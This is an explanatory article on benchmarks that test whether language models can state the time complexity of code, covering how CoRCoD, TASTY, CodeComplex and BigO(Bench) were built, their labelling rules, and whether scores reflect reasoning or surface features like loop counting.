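# Benchmarks that ask language models for the time complexity of code: how they are built and whether their scores show reasoning

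## What the task is and what would count as reasoning

A time-complexity benchmark is a collection of computer programs, each paired with the correct answer to how quickly its work grows as its input grows. Researchers give a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) the text of a program but no way to run it, then compare the model's answer with the stored one. Programmers make the same judgement all the time, because code that copes with a thousand records can stall on a million. Sikka, Satya and colleagues (2019), in *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction*, built what was, to their knowledge, the first public dataset for the task. They hoped for tools that would grade submitted code and give developers feedback as they write. *CodeComplex* (Baik, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the task to measure how well language models reason.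 A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the model had no easier way to get it, whereas a grading tool that is usually right is useful however it reaches its answers.

### Growth rates and the worst case

Here are two small functions in the programming language Python.

```python
def f(n):
    turns = 0
    while n > 1:
        n = n - 1
        turns = turns + 1
    return turns

def g(n):
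    turns = 0
    while n > 1:
        n = n // 2
        turns = turns + 1
    return turns
```

Each function counts how many times its loop runs before n reaches 1. f subtracts 1 on each iteration, so it needs 999 iterations for an input of 1,000 and 999,999 for an input of a million. g halves n on each iteration (`//` divides and drops any remainder), so it needs 9 iterations for a thousand and 19 for a million. Doubling the input roughly doubles the number of iterations f needs and adds one iteration to g.

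Big-O notation records this difference and omits the rest. Let T(n) be the number of steps a program takes on an input of size n. Then T(n) = O(h(n)) if there are constants c > 0 and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·h(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Suppose f takes a steps outside its loop and b steps on each pass through it. Its total is at most a + bn steps, which is at most (a + b)n for n ≥ 1, so f is O(n), or linear. By the same argument, g is O(log n), or logarithmic. The constants a and b, which depend on the machine, do not appear in the result. Sikka and colleagues stress that time complexity differs from execution time, which varies with the processor and the operating system.

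The other common growth rates are O(1), where the work stays below a fixed limit whatever the input, O(n log n), which is typical of good sorting methods, O(n²), O(n³), and exponential growth such as O(2ⁿ), where each extra unit of input multiplies the work. A benchmark uses a handful of these as its possible answers and calls them complexity classes. (Theorists also use "complexity class" for families of problems such as P and NP, which is a separate idea.)

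By the definition above, f is also O(n²), since a big-O bound can be arbitrarily loose. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) point out in *BigO(Bench)* that only a tight bound, which holds from below as well as from above, fixes the growth rate. Benchmarks use O to label the tight bound, so they count "quadratic" as a wrong answer for f.

A program can also take different numbers of steps on inputs of the same size. Quick Sort, a standard sorting method, takes on the order of n log n steps on a list in random order and n² on one that is nearly sorted. The worst-case complexity is the growth rate of T_worst(n), the largest number of steps over all inputs of size n. Chambon and colleagues prefer it to an average because an average requires an assumption about which inputs will turn up, and for Quick Sort the answer depends entirely on that assumption. The meaning of "size" also varies. For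 f it is the value of a number, and for a list it is usually the length. For a function that takes both, someone has to choose a definition.

### Reading a program and running it

One way to find a program's growth rate is to time it on inputs of several sizes and see which curve fits. Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) describe this as the usual empirical method in *TASTY*, and propose language models partly to reduce the number of runs. Chambon and colleagues used the same method to produce their labels, and they call the result an estimate from finitely many executions rather than a proof about the program. Such an estimate depends on the inputs chosen, so anyone who times Quick Sort only on shuffled lists will measure n log n and miss the n² case.

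Static code reasoning means working out a property of a program from its text, without running it. A person who reads the code can look for the input that would make it slow, and can argue about every input size at once. Tracing the program by hand on one input is not enough, because it gives only one output and one step count, and a complexity class is a claim about infinitely many inputs.

### Why no procedure works for every program

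Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and input and always tell correctly whether the program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and it carries over to complexity. Suppose somebody had a procedure that gave the growth rate of every program. Take any program P with any input x, and build a new program Q around them:

```
def Q(n):
    simulate the first n steps of P on x
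    if P has stopped by then:
        for i in range(n):
            for j in range(n):
                do nothing
```

If P never stops, Q only runs the simulation, so its running time grows linearly with n, assuming each simulated step takes a fixed amount of time. If P stops after k steps, Q also runs both loops whenever n is at least k, so its running time grows as n². A procedure that could always tell whether Q is linear or quadratic could therefore always tell whether P stops, and Turing showed that no such procedure exists.

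The theorem rules out one method that is right about all programs, but leaves open that people can prove the right answer for each program in a given collection. Sikka and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that estimating code complexity is "mathematically impossible". In the first version of the CodeComplex paper, Baik, Jeon and colleagues (2024) cite the same theorem and turn to programming competitions, where inputs and expected outputs exist. Each competition problem has a written statement, limits on the input and a set of tests, and many people submit solutions. A solution that passes has finished within a time limit on every test input, so there is good reason to think that the question about its worst case has an answer.

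But Q also finishes on every input, so finishing is not enough. The kind of program that competitors write probably helps more. Such a program is usually short and relies on loops, sorting and a few standard data structures, and its writer had to judge in advance whether it would be fast enough.

### Four datasets

Most work on the task uses one of four collections. CoRCoD (2019), by Sikka and colleagues, has 932 Java programs from the contest site Codeforces in five classes, from O(1) to O(n²), though later papers give the count as 929 or 933. TASTY (2023), by Moudgalya and colleagues, has 1,410 C++ and 1,373 Python programs from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, with labels for both time and memory use. CodeComplex began as a smaller, Java-only set, which the TASTY team used in their experiments. Since 2024 it has had 4,900 Java and 4,900 Python programs, which people labelled by reading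 the code. BigO(Bench) (2025), from Meta and the French research institute Inria, has 1,190,250 Python solutions to 3,105 problems, with labels based on running times. It also tests whether models can write programs of a required complexity.

### One item from CodeComplex

Among the failure cases that Baik and colleagues print is a short Java program that reads a number and a string, and counts the places where three letters x stand in a row. Translated into Python, it goes through these steps:

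```python
def check(text):
    if "xxx" not in text:
        return 0
    found = 0
    for k in range(2, len(text)):
        if text[k] == text[k - 1] == text[k - 2] == "x":
            found = found + 1
    return found

n = int(input())
word = input()
print(check(word))
```

The prompt for language models casts the model as a "world expert" on the properties of code that affect time complexity, inserts the program, and demands "ONLY the time complexity in ONE WORD", in the structured text format JSON. It permits seven answers:

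| Permitted word | Complexity class |
|---|---|
| constant | O(1) |
| logn | O(log n) |
| linear | O(n) |
| nlogn | O(n log n) |
| quadratic | O(n²) |
| cubic | O(n³) |
| np | exponential |

The last word is a misnomer, because NP is a family of problems and the label is about how long a program runs.

The correct answer is "linear", and a reader can work it out in a few steps. The program reads the integer n but never uses it again, so the running time depends only on the length of the string. The test for "xxx" at the top of `check` scans the string once. The loop then runs once for each letter from the third onwards and looks at no more than three letters each time. The scan and the loop run one after the other, so their running times add rather than multiply. One of the models Baik and colleagues trained answered O(1). They suspect that it overlooked the `check` function or treated the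 function's argument as a constant.

When the correct class is "linear", plain accuracy gives that answer 1 and any other answer 0. Baik and colleagues also report a score with partial credit, 1 − |p − r|/7 averaged over all items, where p and r are the positions of the predicted and correct classes in the table's order. "Constant" is two places from "linear", so it scores 5/7.

The format is still used in *CodeWalk* (2026), which takes 277 Python programs from CodeComplex, at most one per problem, and links several into a chain of function calls. The model then chooses the worst-case complexity class of the whole chain from a fixed list. Only an exact match counts as correct, and an answer is marked wrong if the scoring script can't extract a class from it.

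The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists four fields for each item in an earlier release: the source code, the label, the name of the problem and where it came from. The model sees only the code. That is usually enough to determine the time complexity, but one Python program in CodeComplex loops over the words of its input and still counts as O(1), because the problem statement fixes the number of words at three. Nobody could derive that label from the code alone. Baik and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future versions include the problem description.

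### A working definition of reasoning

For many programs, a model could skip the steps above and find the label by counting loops, since one loop usually means linear time and a loop inside a loop usually means quadratic. Loop nesting is a surface feature, meaning a property of the text that correlates with the label but does not determine it. Counting loops gives the wrong label for the next function, which finds the longest run of equal letters in a string.

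```python
def longest_run(s):
    best = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(s):
        j = i
        while j < len(s) and s[j] == s[i]:
            j = j + 1
        best = max(best, j - i)
        i = j
    return best
```

The function has a loop inside a loop, but it runs in linear time. The inner loop moves to the end of a run of identical letters, and the line `i = j` makes the outer loop continue from there, so the inner loop passes each letter once. A string of 1,000 letters therefore takes 1,000 inner iterations in total, whatever the letters are. Replacing `i = j` with `i = i + 1` keeps the loops nested and the result the same for every string, but on 1,000 copies of one letter the inner loop now takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 1 = 500,500 iterations, and the worst case becomes quadratic.

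A model can answer "quadratic" for both versions by counting loops, or "linear" for both by recognising the task and recalling its usual solution. Either way, it gets one of the two right without working out how often the inner loop runs.

For present purposes, then, a model reasons about complexity to the extent that its answers behave in the following way:

- They follow the facts that determine the growth rate: which parts of the input can grow, how often each loop and recursive call runs as they do, and what each library call costs. The revealing programs are those, like `longest_run`, where these facts and the surface features point to different answers.
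- They stay the same under a label-preserving change, an edit to text that has no bearing on the growth rate, such as new variable names or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop.
- They change, and to the right class, under a label-changing change, such as the edit that separates f from g.

This definition is based on behaviour, so it does not require the model to think as a person does, and it leaves open what happens inside the model. A model with a long enough list of surface features could handle any particular set of edits, so passing is stronger evidence of reasoning when the edits are more varied.

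Accuracy alone may not distinguish reasoning from reliance on surface features. Sikka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CoRCoD with one surface feature at a time. Nested-loop depth alone gave 66% accuracy, averaged over several classification algorithms, compared with about 41% for always answering O(n), the most common class. They also tried early versions of both kinds of edit on a small classifier that used each program's syntax tree. After they renamed variables and methods in 50 programs that it had classified correctly, it still classified 84% or 89% correctly, depending on how they encoded the tree. When they replaced the input variables of 50 programs with constants, making the correct answer O(1), it gave that answer for only 17% or 13%. The classifier relied little on names, but it was also poor at identifying which variable the running time depended on.

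Baik and colleagues propose, as future work, giving models obfuscated code that does the same thing in an unfamiliar form. This label-preserving test would detect a model that relies on familiar-looking code. But a model that always answered "linear" would give the same answer after obfuscation, so the test also needs edits that change the label.

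## Collecting programs from competition archives

To detect a model that just counts loops, a benchmark needs programs like `longest_run`, and whether it has them depends on where its builders found their programs. Writing thousands of varied programs by hand would take too long. All of the four datasets except TASTY use submissions to programming contests, mostly from Codeforces.

### What an archive offers

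Codeforces holds weekly contests with tens of thousands of participants. Such contests typically give competitors about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Competitors cannot see most of the tests, and their programs must stay within time and memory limits.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, gathered much of this material into a dataset called CodeContests. The AI company DeepMind used it to train AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. The training set has 13,328 problems, with an average of 493 submissions per problem in C++, 281 in Python and 148 in Java, or about 12 million in all. The dataset includes both correct and incorrect submissions. Its download page lists Codeforces and four similar sites as sources.

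Contest programs suit a complexity benchmark in several ways. Each one is complete, so nobody has to guess the running time of a missing function, and the tests give some evidence that the program works. The training programs in CodeContests all appeared by 14 July 2021, before language models wrote much code, which fits Baik and colleagues' statement that CodeComplex contains no machine-generated programs. The early date also means that today's models may have been pretrained on them. The greatest advantage is probably that many people solve the same problem. Their solutions can differ in growth rate, like the two versions of `longest_run`, and so expose a model that only recalls the usual answer.

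The supply of programs is hardly a constraint. AtCoder, another contest site, advertises more than 5,000 problems and 30 million accepted solutions for licensing.

Some accepted programs are wrong. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, describe a check of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems in CodeContests, in which extra random tests exposed incorrect programs. This does little harm to a complexity benchmark, because an incorrect program still has a time complexity.

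Slow programs can also pass a dataset's tests. Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so CodeContests lacks many of the large inputs that expose slow code. Li and colleagues manually examined one solution to each of 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the CodeContests tests. They found that 4% were wrong and 46% were either wrong or too slow. The 46% figure does not apply to human submissions that Codeforces accepted, because Codeforces runs the full tests.

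### From 128 million submissions to 4,900 programs

Baik and colleagues give the following numbers for the Java half of CodeComplex.

| Stage | What remains | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 128,000,000 programs | |
| Java only | 4,086,507 programs | Other languages |
| Passed every test | 2,034,925 programs for 7,843 problems | Wrong, crashing and too-slow programs |
| Candidates for the seven classes | About 15,000 programs for about 500 problems | Problems with few submissions or with other growth rates |
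| Final dataset | 4,900 programs | Programs that the annotators rejected or did not use |

The 128 million submissions are attributed to CodeContests, but the published dataset is about a tenth of that size, so it can't be the source. They probably came from a wider record of Codeforces submissions.

Baik and colleagues grouped the problems by the technique that Codeforces lists for them, such as sorting or depth-first search, before anyone labelled a program. They explain that problems solved by the same technique tend to have similar complexities. This similarity helps human annotators, and it would equally help a model that recognised the technique without counting the program's steps.

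The team inspected around 800 problems and dropped about 15 entirely because they involved growth rates outside the seven classes, such as O(n⁵) or O(log log n), although some of their solutions might have fitted. These exclusions explain only a small part of the fall from 800 problems to 500. The preference for problems with many submissions may explain more.

Annotators also rejected programs that use a limit from the problem statement in place of the input. If the problem limits n to at most 1,000, a program can loop 1,000 times whatever n is, so its running time is constant. Leaving such programs out avoids arguments about the label but also removes a good test of whether a model detects that the number of iterations doesn't depend on n.

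The last step, from 15,000 programs to 4,900, is the least clear. Baik and colleagues mention that some programs were too difficult to analyse because of their complicated structure, but they don't say how many there were or what happened to them. If the annotators skipped these, the benchmark over-represents programs that are easy for people to analyse, and these may be easy for models too. The final set contains about one in 415 of the correct Java programs, covering only 269 problems, so accuracy on it is a poor estimate of accuracy on Codeforces submissions in general. Baik and colleagues don't give the counts at each step for Python.

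### How the other three teams chose

Chambon and colleagues label programs by running them, so they can keep far more. They began with the correct Python solutions in CodeContests, 1,485,888 programs for 8,139 problems. They then removed problems that had fewer than 50 solutions, used unusual data types, or had no working parser to split the input into variables. This left 1,190,250 programs for 3,105 problems.

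The filters removed 62% of the problems but only 20% of the programs, because the discarded problems had about 59 solutions each on average, while the remaining ones have about 383. Popular problems are often easy, and BigO(Bench) has more easy problems than hard ones. Of the 2,372 problems with a known difficulty level, 942 are at level A, the easiest, and 321 are at level D or above.

For the time-complexity test, Chambon and colleagues selected 640 programs for 311 problems. They kept only problems whose solutions fall into more than one complexity class, which directly guards against models recalling the usual answer. Another filter removes programs whose syntax tree is unlikely for their measured class. Such a mismatch can reveal a measuring error, but it can also be genuine, as with the nested loops of `longest_run`. To the extent that the filter removes programs with genuine mismatches,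 it makes counting loops look more reliable than it is.

Sikka and colleagues collected the Java programs in CoRCoD directly from Codeforces, choosing nearly 400 problems from 170 contests. They took accepted programs and programs that exceeded the time limit after passing at least four tests. For 120 of the problems, they gathered four or five solutions with different complexities, which make up more than half of the dataset's 932 programs. They dropped complexity classes with too few examples.

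For TASTY, Moudgalya and colleagues scraped programs from GeeksforGeeks along with the complexities stated on the same pages. Their scripts failed to extract the complexity for about 500 programs in each language, so they looked those up by hand. They did this only for C++ and Python, so the dataset leaves out the C#, Java and JavaScript programs they had also scraped. In both languages, 82.3% of the programs are linear or quadratic, which they attribute to interview-preparation sites choosing instructive examples. Code that teaches a complexity probably also makes it easy to see, so surface features may predict complexity especially well in this dataset.

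The four datasets are not independent. CodeComplex includes 317 programs from CoRCoD, and both CodeComplex and BigO(Bench) rely on CodeContests. Moudgalya and colleagues noticed comments in CoRCoD that seem to come from GeeksforGeeks, perhaps because competitors paste tutorial code into their submissions. Good results on two of these benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated ones.

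### Removing comments

Programmers sometimes write a function's complexity in a comment above it, such as `# O(n log n)`. A model can copy the answer from the comment without analysing the function. Baik and colleagues deleted all comments from CodeComplex because models could exploit them. They report no accuracies with the comments left in, so the effect on scores is unknown. TASTY still has at least the comments that credit each program's contributor.

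Deleting comments leaves method and class names in the code. A method called `lower_bound` is very likely a binary search, which takes logarithmic time. One of the failure cases in the CodeComplex paper has a main class called `round111A`, which looks like a contest number and a problem letter. A model that had seen discussion of that contest could use the name to identify the problem.

### Removing unused code

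Many competitors paste the same stock of ready-made functions into every submission and use only a few of them. Baik and colleagues remove the rest, a step known as dead-code elimination. In their general description it covers unused variables, functions and classes, as well as statements that can never run. The procedure they set out for Java is narrower:

1. Parse the program into a syntax tree.
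2. Find the methods and classes whose names appear in no method call, class declaration or argument.
3. Delete the declarations of those methods and classes.

Their example is a 211-line program that reads pairs of numbers and runs Euclid's algorithm on each pair, repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder when divided by the smaller. The file also has two binary searches, a function for raising numbers to powers, and methods for reading kinds of input that never occur. Cleaning cuts it to 101 lines. One unused function, `gcd`, survives because it calls itself, so its name appears in a method call. When Sikka and colleagues extracted features from CoRCoD, they counted only the methods reachable from the main function, which would have excluded `gcd`.

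Baik and colleagues report that their model answered O(log n) for the full program and O(1) for the cleaned one, and they count O(1) as correct. The deleted binary searches may have prompted the O(log n) answer. But that answer is also defensible, because the number of iterations in Euclid's algorithm grows with the logarithm of the smaller number. The program is O(1) only if a pair of numbers counts as an input of fixed size. So the example shows that unused code can change a model's answer, but it does not clearly show that cleaning corrected a mistake.

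The cleaned program, as printed, also has a bug. The original loop subtracts 1 from n for each pair, but the cleaned version omits this step, so the loop never reaches its stopping condition. This may be an error in one listing, since other programs in the paper keep their counters. If the cleaning tool removed such steps throughout the dataset, some labels would no longer match their programs.

Baik and colleagues also measured accuracy on the whole dataset before and after cleaning. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The decision tree and random forest are simple classifiers that use features such as the number of loops. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are small language models for code, which the team trained on the task. The last two rows show results for general chatbots from early 2024.

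| Model | Java before | Java after | Python before | Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.6 | 48.6 | 21.1 | 38.8 |
| Random forest | 43.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 40.8 |
| CodeBERT | 59.7 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 57.8 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| CodeT5 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 34.0 | 32.4 | 33.5 | 35.1 |

Removing code improved the scores of 11 of the 12 models on Java, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. On Python, eight of the nine language models got slightly worse. Baik and colleagues attribute the difference to Python programs being short, which leaves less to remove. That does not explain why two of the simple classifiers gained almost 18 points on Python. Removing code changes the counts that these classifiers use, but such a large gain is surprising when the programs are short.

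Moudgalya and colleagues report larger gains from cleaning on the earlier Java-only version of CodeComplex, of 4.5 points for CodeBERT, 11.8 for GraphCodeBERT and 2.7 for CodeT5. However, they took the scores without cleaning from the dataset's builders and trained the models themselves for the scores with cleaning, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. They also point out that these models could read only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so shortening a program leaves less of it beyond that limit. An improvement that comes from fitting in more of the program is little evidence of better reasoning, and it matters less for current models, which can read far more.

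Under the guidelines, annotators ignore code that never runs, so removing it correctly does not change a program's label. The small changes in language models' average accuracy could mean that their answers are stable, or that many answers changed in ways that cancelled out, as the Euclid example suggests. Cleaning also makes the benchmark easier in one respect, because it does some of the work of identifying which code runs. That work is part of static code reasoning, and Baik and colleagues list unused code among the main causes of error.

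### What competition code leaves out

The programs in CodeComplex are self-contained and average 64.5 lines in Java and 31.9 in Python. In a large code base, a slow operation may be several calls away in another file. A score on short programs is no evidence that a model would find that operation, which is why some benchmarks use real-world code. Older models did worse on longer programs. GraphCodeBERT got 74.6% of the shortest Java programs right and 39.4% of those longer than 512 tokens, though its input limit must explain part of the drop.

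Contest problems state what every input is and how large it can be, but a benchmark's labels can still omit how the inputs interact. CoRCoD labels a program that takes O(n·m) steps as O(n²). If n is a million and m is ten, n·m is ten million and n² is a trillion. A correct answer of "quadratic" here doesn't show that the model can identify which inputs multiply, which a developer would need to know. BigO(Bench) supports a stronger conclusion on this point because it has problems with up to 11 inputs and treats O(n·m) as a separate class.

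Leaving out unusual growth rates probably has little effect on scores for contest programs, because it removed only about 2% of the problems inspected for CodeComplex. But it does change what a correct answer means, because a model that chooses from seven classes never has to derive a rate such as O(√n), the running time of testing whether n is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root. Baik and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks ask for a formula instead.

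Time limits can exclude slow solutions when inputs are large. Li and colleagues print a Codeforces problem called "Backspace", with strings of up to 100,000 letters and a two-second limit. A linear solution needs a few hundred thousand steps, but a quadratic one may need ten billion, usually too many for two seconds. Most accepted solutions to such a problem will therefore be fast, so a model can often find the label by recognising the task and assuming that the programmer solved it well. The assumption is less safe when the inputs are small, because slow solutions pass as well. Baik and colleagues found many accepted programs that were not optimal.

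Even with large inputs, the time limit does not guarantee a particular complexity class. AlphaCode's solution to "Backspace", which Li and colleagues present as correct, repeatedly removes the first element of a Python list. Python shifts all the remaining elements each time, so the worst case is quadratic, although the main loop looks linear. Shifting is very fast, so a program like this can sometimes finish in time.

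Time limits exclude programs that work on small inputs but run too slowly on large ones, which are the programs a developer would most like a model to catch. High accuracy on accepted solutions is therefore better evidence that a model can classify efficient contest code than that it can spot an accidental slowdown. CoRCoD is the only one of the four datasets whose builders deliberately included programs that had exceeded the time limit.

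## Rules for deciding the correct label

A program's input can grow in several ways. For example, a list can get longer, or the numbers in it can get larger. The program's time complexity therefore depends on what n measures. Benchmark builders have to define n before they label any programs, and a model that uses a different definition can analyse a program correctly and still be marked wrong.

### What n can measure

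The function f, which subtracts 1 from n until n reaches 1, takes linear time in the value of n. Theorists more often measure a number by its length in bits (binary digits). A number with b bits can be as large as 2ᵇ − 1, so f may need about 2ᵇ iterations, or about a thousand for 10 bits and about a million for 20. By this measure f is exponential, and the function g, which halves n each time, is linear instead of logarithmic.

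CodeComplex and BigO(Bench) both measure a number by its value and a list or string by its length, as most programmers do. But if a program runs a loop x times for each number x in a list, a list of ten numbers could take ten steps or ten billion, so the program has no worst-case complexity in terms of the list's length alone. To label it, someone has to add the largest value in the list as a second variable or limit that value.

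Chambon and colleagues note that input size can always be measured in total bits, but that inputs with the same number of bits can require very different amounts of work. They instead define n by a method of enlarging an input. They start from an example input, choose which of its parts to enlarge, and let n be the size to which those parts grow. For a program that takes a list and a number, one method lengthens the list, another raises the number, and another does both. Each method can give a different growth rate, so the label's meaning depends on which methods are chosen.

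### The CodeComplex guideline

Baik and colleagues state four core rules in the main text and give a six-point guideline for annotators in an appendix. The table combines these overlapping lists and adds a small example of each instruction.

| Source | Instruction | Small example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Count only variables that the problem supplies as input | A program reads n and keeps its own counter | Only n can measure size |
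| Point 2a | If the input is a number n, measure growth by n | Count down from n to 1 | O(n) |
| Core rule 1, point 2b | With several inputs, use the largest | Read n, then add up n² numbers | O(n) |
| Core rule 4, point 2c | Treat input of fixed size as constant | Find the largest of exactly three numbers | O(1) |
| Core rule 3 | Judge each test case separately | For each of t test cases, compare two numbers | O(1) |
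| Core rule 2, point 4 | Include the cost of library calls | Sort n numbers | O(n log n) |
| Point 3 | Reject programs that use a stated limit in place of the input | Loop 1,000 times because n is at most 1,000 | Unsuitable |
| Point 5 | Ignore code that can never run | A nested loop after a `return` | No effect on the label |
| Point 6 | Mark programs outside the seven classes | Sort n numbers n times | O(n² log n), so no label |

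Even the instruction about code that never runs depends on the problem. Suppose a program uses a slow method only when n is greater than 1,000, and the problem limits n to 1,000. The slow method would run for larger n, but no permitted input triggers it, and the guideline doesn't cover this case.

### Programs with several inputs

The following program reads a table of n rows and m columns and adds up its entries.

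```python
n, m = map(int, input().split())
total = 0
for _ in range(n):
    for x in input().split():
        total = total + int(x)
print(total)
```

It takes about n·m steps. By their published rules, three of the datasets would label it in three ways:

| Dataset | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CoRCoD | O(n²) | The annotators record n·m as n² |
| CodeComplex | O(n) | The largest input is the list of n·m entries, and the program reads each entry once |
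| BigO(Bench) | O(n×m) | Each dimension has its own variable |

Code that visits every entry in a square table can correctly be described as linear in the number of entries or quadratic in the number of rows. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it takes about a million steps. A developer who hears only "linear" may expect a table twice as wide and twice as tall to take twice as long, when it takes four times as long.

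A model that counts loops will answer "quadratic" here, and so will a model that carefully counts the steps and expresses them in terms of the number of rows. CodeComplex marks both wrong and CoRCoD marks both right, so neither benchmark can distinguish the two models on this item. Baik and colleagues report that their own experts also annotated the programs CodeComplex reuses from CoRCoD, so some programs may have different labels in the two datasets.

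The "largest" input can be hard to identify. One of the CodeComplex failure cases is a program that compares every pair among n numbers and then answers m questions, each in a fixed number of steps. It takes on the order of n² + m steps and is labeled "quadratic". If the problem allowed as many as n² questions, m would be the largest input, and the program would be linear by the guideline's example. A reader therefore needs to know how the problem limits n and m relative to each other. The tool behind BigO(Bench) avoids this issue because it can return O(n² + m) as a label.

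Graphs, networks of points joined by edges, raise the same difficulty. A program that visits all n points and all m edges takes on the order of n + m steps. Chambon and colleagues explain that the running time grows linearly with n if m stays close to n, and quadratically if most pairs of points are joined by an edge, so only a label with both variables describes the program fully. That label is available only if the code that parses the input separates the points from the edges. If that code returns the graph as one argument, even BigO(Bench) has to use a single variable.

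The first core rule also lists output size as a parameter, but it bases the measurement on the largest input. A program that reads n and prints every pair of numbers up to n prints about n² lines, so its running time is quadratic in its input but linear in its output. Measuring by the largest input favours the label "quadratic", and the six-point guideline doesn't mention output.

### The cost of library calls and basic operations

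A line such as `items.sort()` contains no visible loop, so annotators have to know its time complexity. Sikka and colleagues assigned fixed complexities to such operations in CoRCoD's Java programs. Sorting takes O(n log n). Adding or finding an item takes O(log n) in a TreeSet or TreeMap, which keep their items in order, and O(1) in a HashSet or HashMap.

The O(1) figure for a hash table lookup is an average. A hash table, such as Java's `HashSet` or Python's `set`, computes a slot for each item and looks for the item there. If the items spread out over the slots, each search is short. If they all land in the same slot, a simple hash table compares each new item with all the earlier ones, so adding n different items takes 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Chambon and colleagues point out that someone can choose integers that collide this way in Python, and that competitive programmers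 guard against such inputs.

A Python program that puts n numbers into a set takes quadratic time in the worst case, when the numbers are chosen to collide. CoRCoD's convention would make it linear, and BigO(Bench) will normally label it linear too, because randomly generated inputs don't contain deliberate collisions. Baik and colleagues tell their annotators to include the time taken by hash table operations but don't specify whether to use the average or the worst case. A model that takes collisions into account is more likely to be marked wrong than one that overlooks them, even though its analysis is more complete.

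Time complexity can also depend on the interpreter, the software that runs the program. Chambon and colleagues describe a loop that builds a string by adding one character at a time. If each addition copies the whole string so far, the loop takes quadratic time. The standard Python interpreter can often extend the string in place, which makes the loop linear, but not if the program keeps a second reference to the string. BigO(Bench)'s labels include the effects of such optimisations, and its prompt tells the model to take them into account.

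The correct label can depend on how long arithmetic is assumed to take. A loop that multiplies together all the numbers below n looks linear, but its running time grows faster than that because the product gets longer and each multiplication takes more time. CodeComplex uses an idealised machine on which every memory access takes the same time. Annotators who assume that every multiplication also takes the same time will label the loop "linear".

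### Test cases and inputs of fixed size

Many contest problems put several test cases in one input file, with the number of cases on the first line. CodeComplex counts the work for one case. The effect of this rule can be invisible in the code:

```python
for _ in range(int(input())):
    x = int(input())
    print(2 * x)
```

If the first line of the input gives the length of a list, this program is linear. If it gives the number of test cases, each case consists of one doubling, and the program is O(1). The code is identical either way, so analyzing it alone cannot determine which label is correct.

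Annotators can also misapply the rule. The program with the class name `round111A` reads n coins, sorts them by value, and finds the smallest number of coins that are worth more than all the rest. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it adds up the i most valuable coins and then the other n − i, which takes n additions each time. If all the coins have the same value, it tries just over n/2 values of i, so the program is quadratic. With 1,000 such coins, it makes 501 attempts and 501,000 additions, whereas sorting them takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.

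The program is labeled O(n log n), but it takes quadratic time. Baik and colleagues say the outer loop repeats the test cases, so only the sorting counts. However, the program reads all of its input before that loop starts, and the loop goes over values of i. Their model correctly answered "quadratic", though it may have just counted loops. They list this answer as a failure caused by translating nested loops directly into quadratic time.

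CodeComplex labels one Python program O(1). The label depends on the problem statement, which fixes the input at three strings. The program loops over the strings and builds a table of 3 rows and 9 columns, which always takes the same number of steps. The label also requires the strings to be short, because the program reads every character when it splits the input line. The program that searches for "xxx" reads only one string but is linear because that string can be long.

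In BigO(Bench) the three-string program would probably be linear, because the prompt instructs the model to assume that inputs can be as large as possible and to ignore any limits in the problem description. Chambon and colleagues added this instruction after preliminary experiments in which some models treated the input as bounded because of those limits and answered that the program ran in constant time. That answer is defensible if taken literally, since every contest problem limits its input. Every program that always finishes therefore has some maximum number of steps and could be labeled O(1).

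CodeComplex avoids this by treating "exactly three strings" as constant while letting n grow when the problem only sets an upper limit, such as 100,000. Small upper limits fall between these two cases. A program with one loop over n words and another over the letters of each word is linear if no word can have more than ten letters, but can be quadratic if each word can have up to n letters. Baik and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the input can make a quadratic problem run in linear time, but the guideline has no instruction for small upper limits.

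Points 2a and 2c can also conflict. Baik and colleagues count O(1) as correct for the program that runs Euclid's algorithm on pairs of numbers, although larger numbers can take more steps. Point 2c would explain this, because an input of two numbers has a fixed size. But the function f also takes a fixed number of inputs, just one, and it is linear under point 2a. A model can't infer from the code which point the annotators applied.

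These choices also affect benchmarks that reuse the labels. *CodeWalk* calculates the label for a chain of functions from their CodeComplex labels and from how input and output sizes grow along the chain. Suppose one function takes a number n and returns an n-by-n table, and the next function, labeled "linear", adds up the table. The chain is quadratic in n because "linear" refers to the table's n² entries. Taking it to refer to the n rows would give the wrong label for the chain.

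Relying on a fixed input size is even riskier. If a function is O(1) only because its problem always supplies three strings, it stops being O(1) when an earlier function passes it a long list. *CodeWalk* requires that linking two functions not change the meaning of either, and it links them by matching their data types. But a list of three strings has the same type as a list of a thousand, so this check would not reveal the problem.

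### A fixed loop with a logarithmic label

Another CodeComplex failure case is a Java program that finds two hidden numbers by asking questions about them. In outline, it works like this:

```
ask one question about 0 and 0
a = 0, b = 0
for i = 29, 28, ..., 0:
    ask one question about a + 2^i and b
    ask one question about a and b + 2^i
    use the answers to set binary digit i of a and of b
print a and b
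```

The loop runs 30 times, with two questions each time, so the program always asks 61 questions. Its label is O(log n).

The logarithm makes sense as a description of the method, because a general version of the program would need about log₂ N iterations for hidden numbers up to N. Numbers below 2³⁰, for example, have at most 30 binary digits and need 30 iterations. But this program never reads N. The number 29 is written into the code, so the program makes 61 queries whether the hidden numbers are 3 and 5 or close to a billion. If they were above 2³⁰ − 1, it would take just as long and print a wrong answer.

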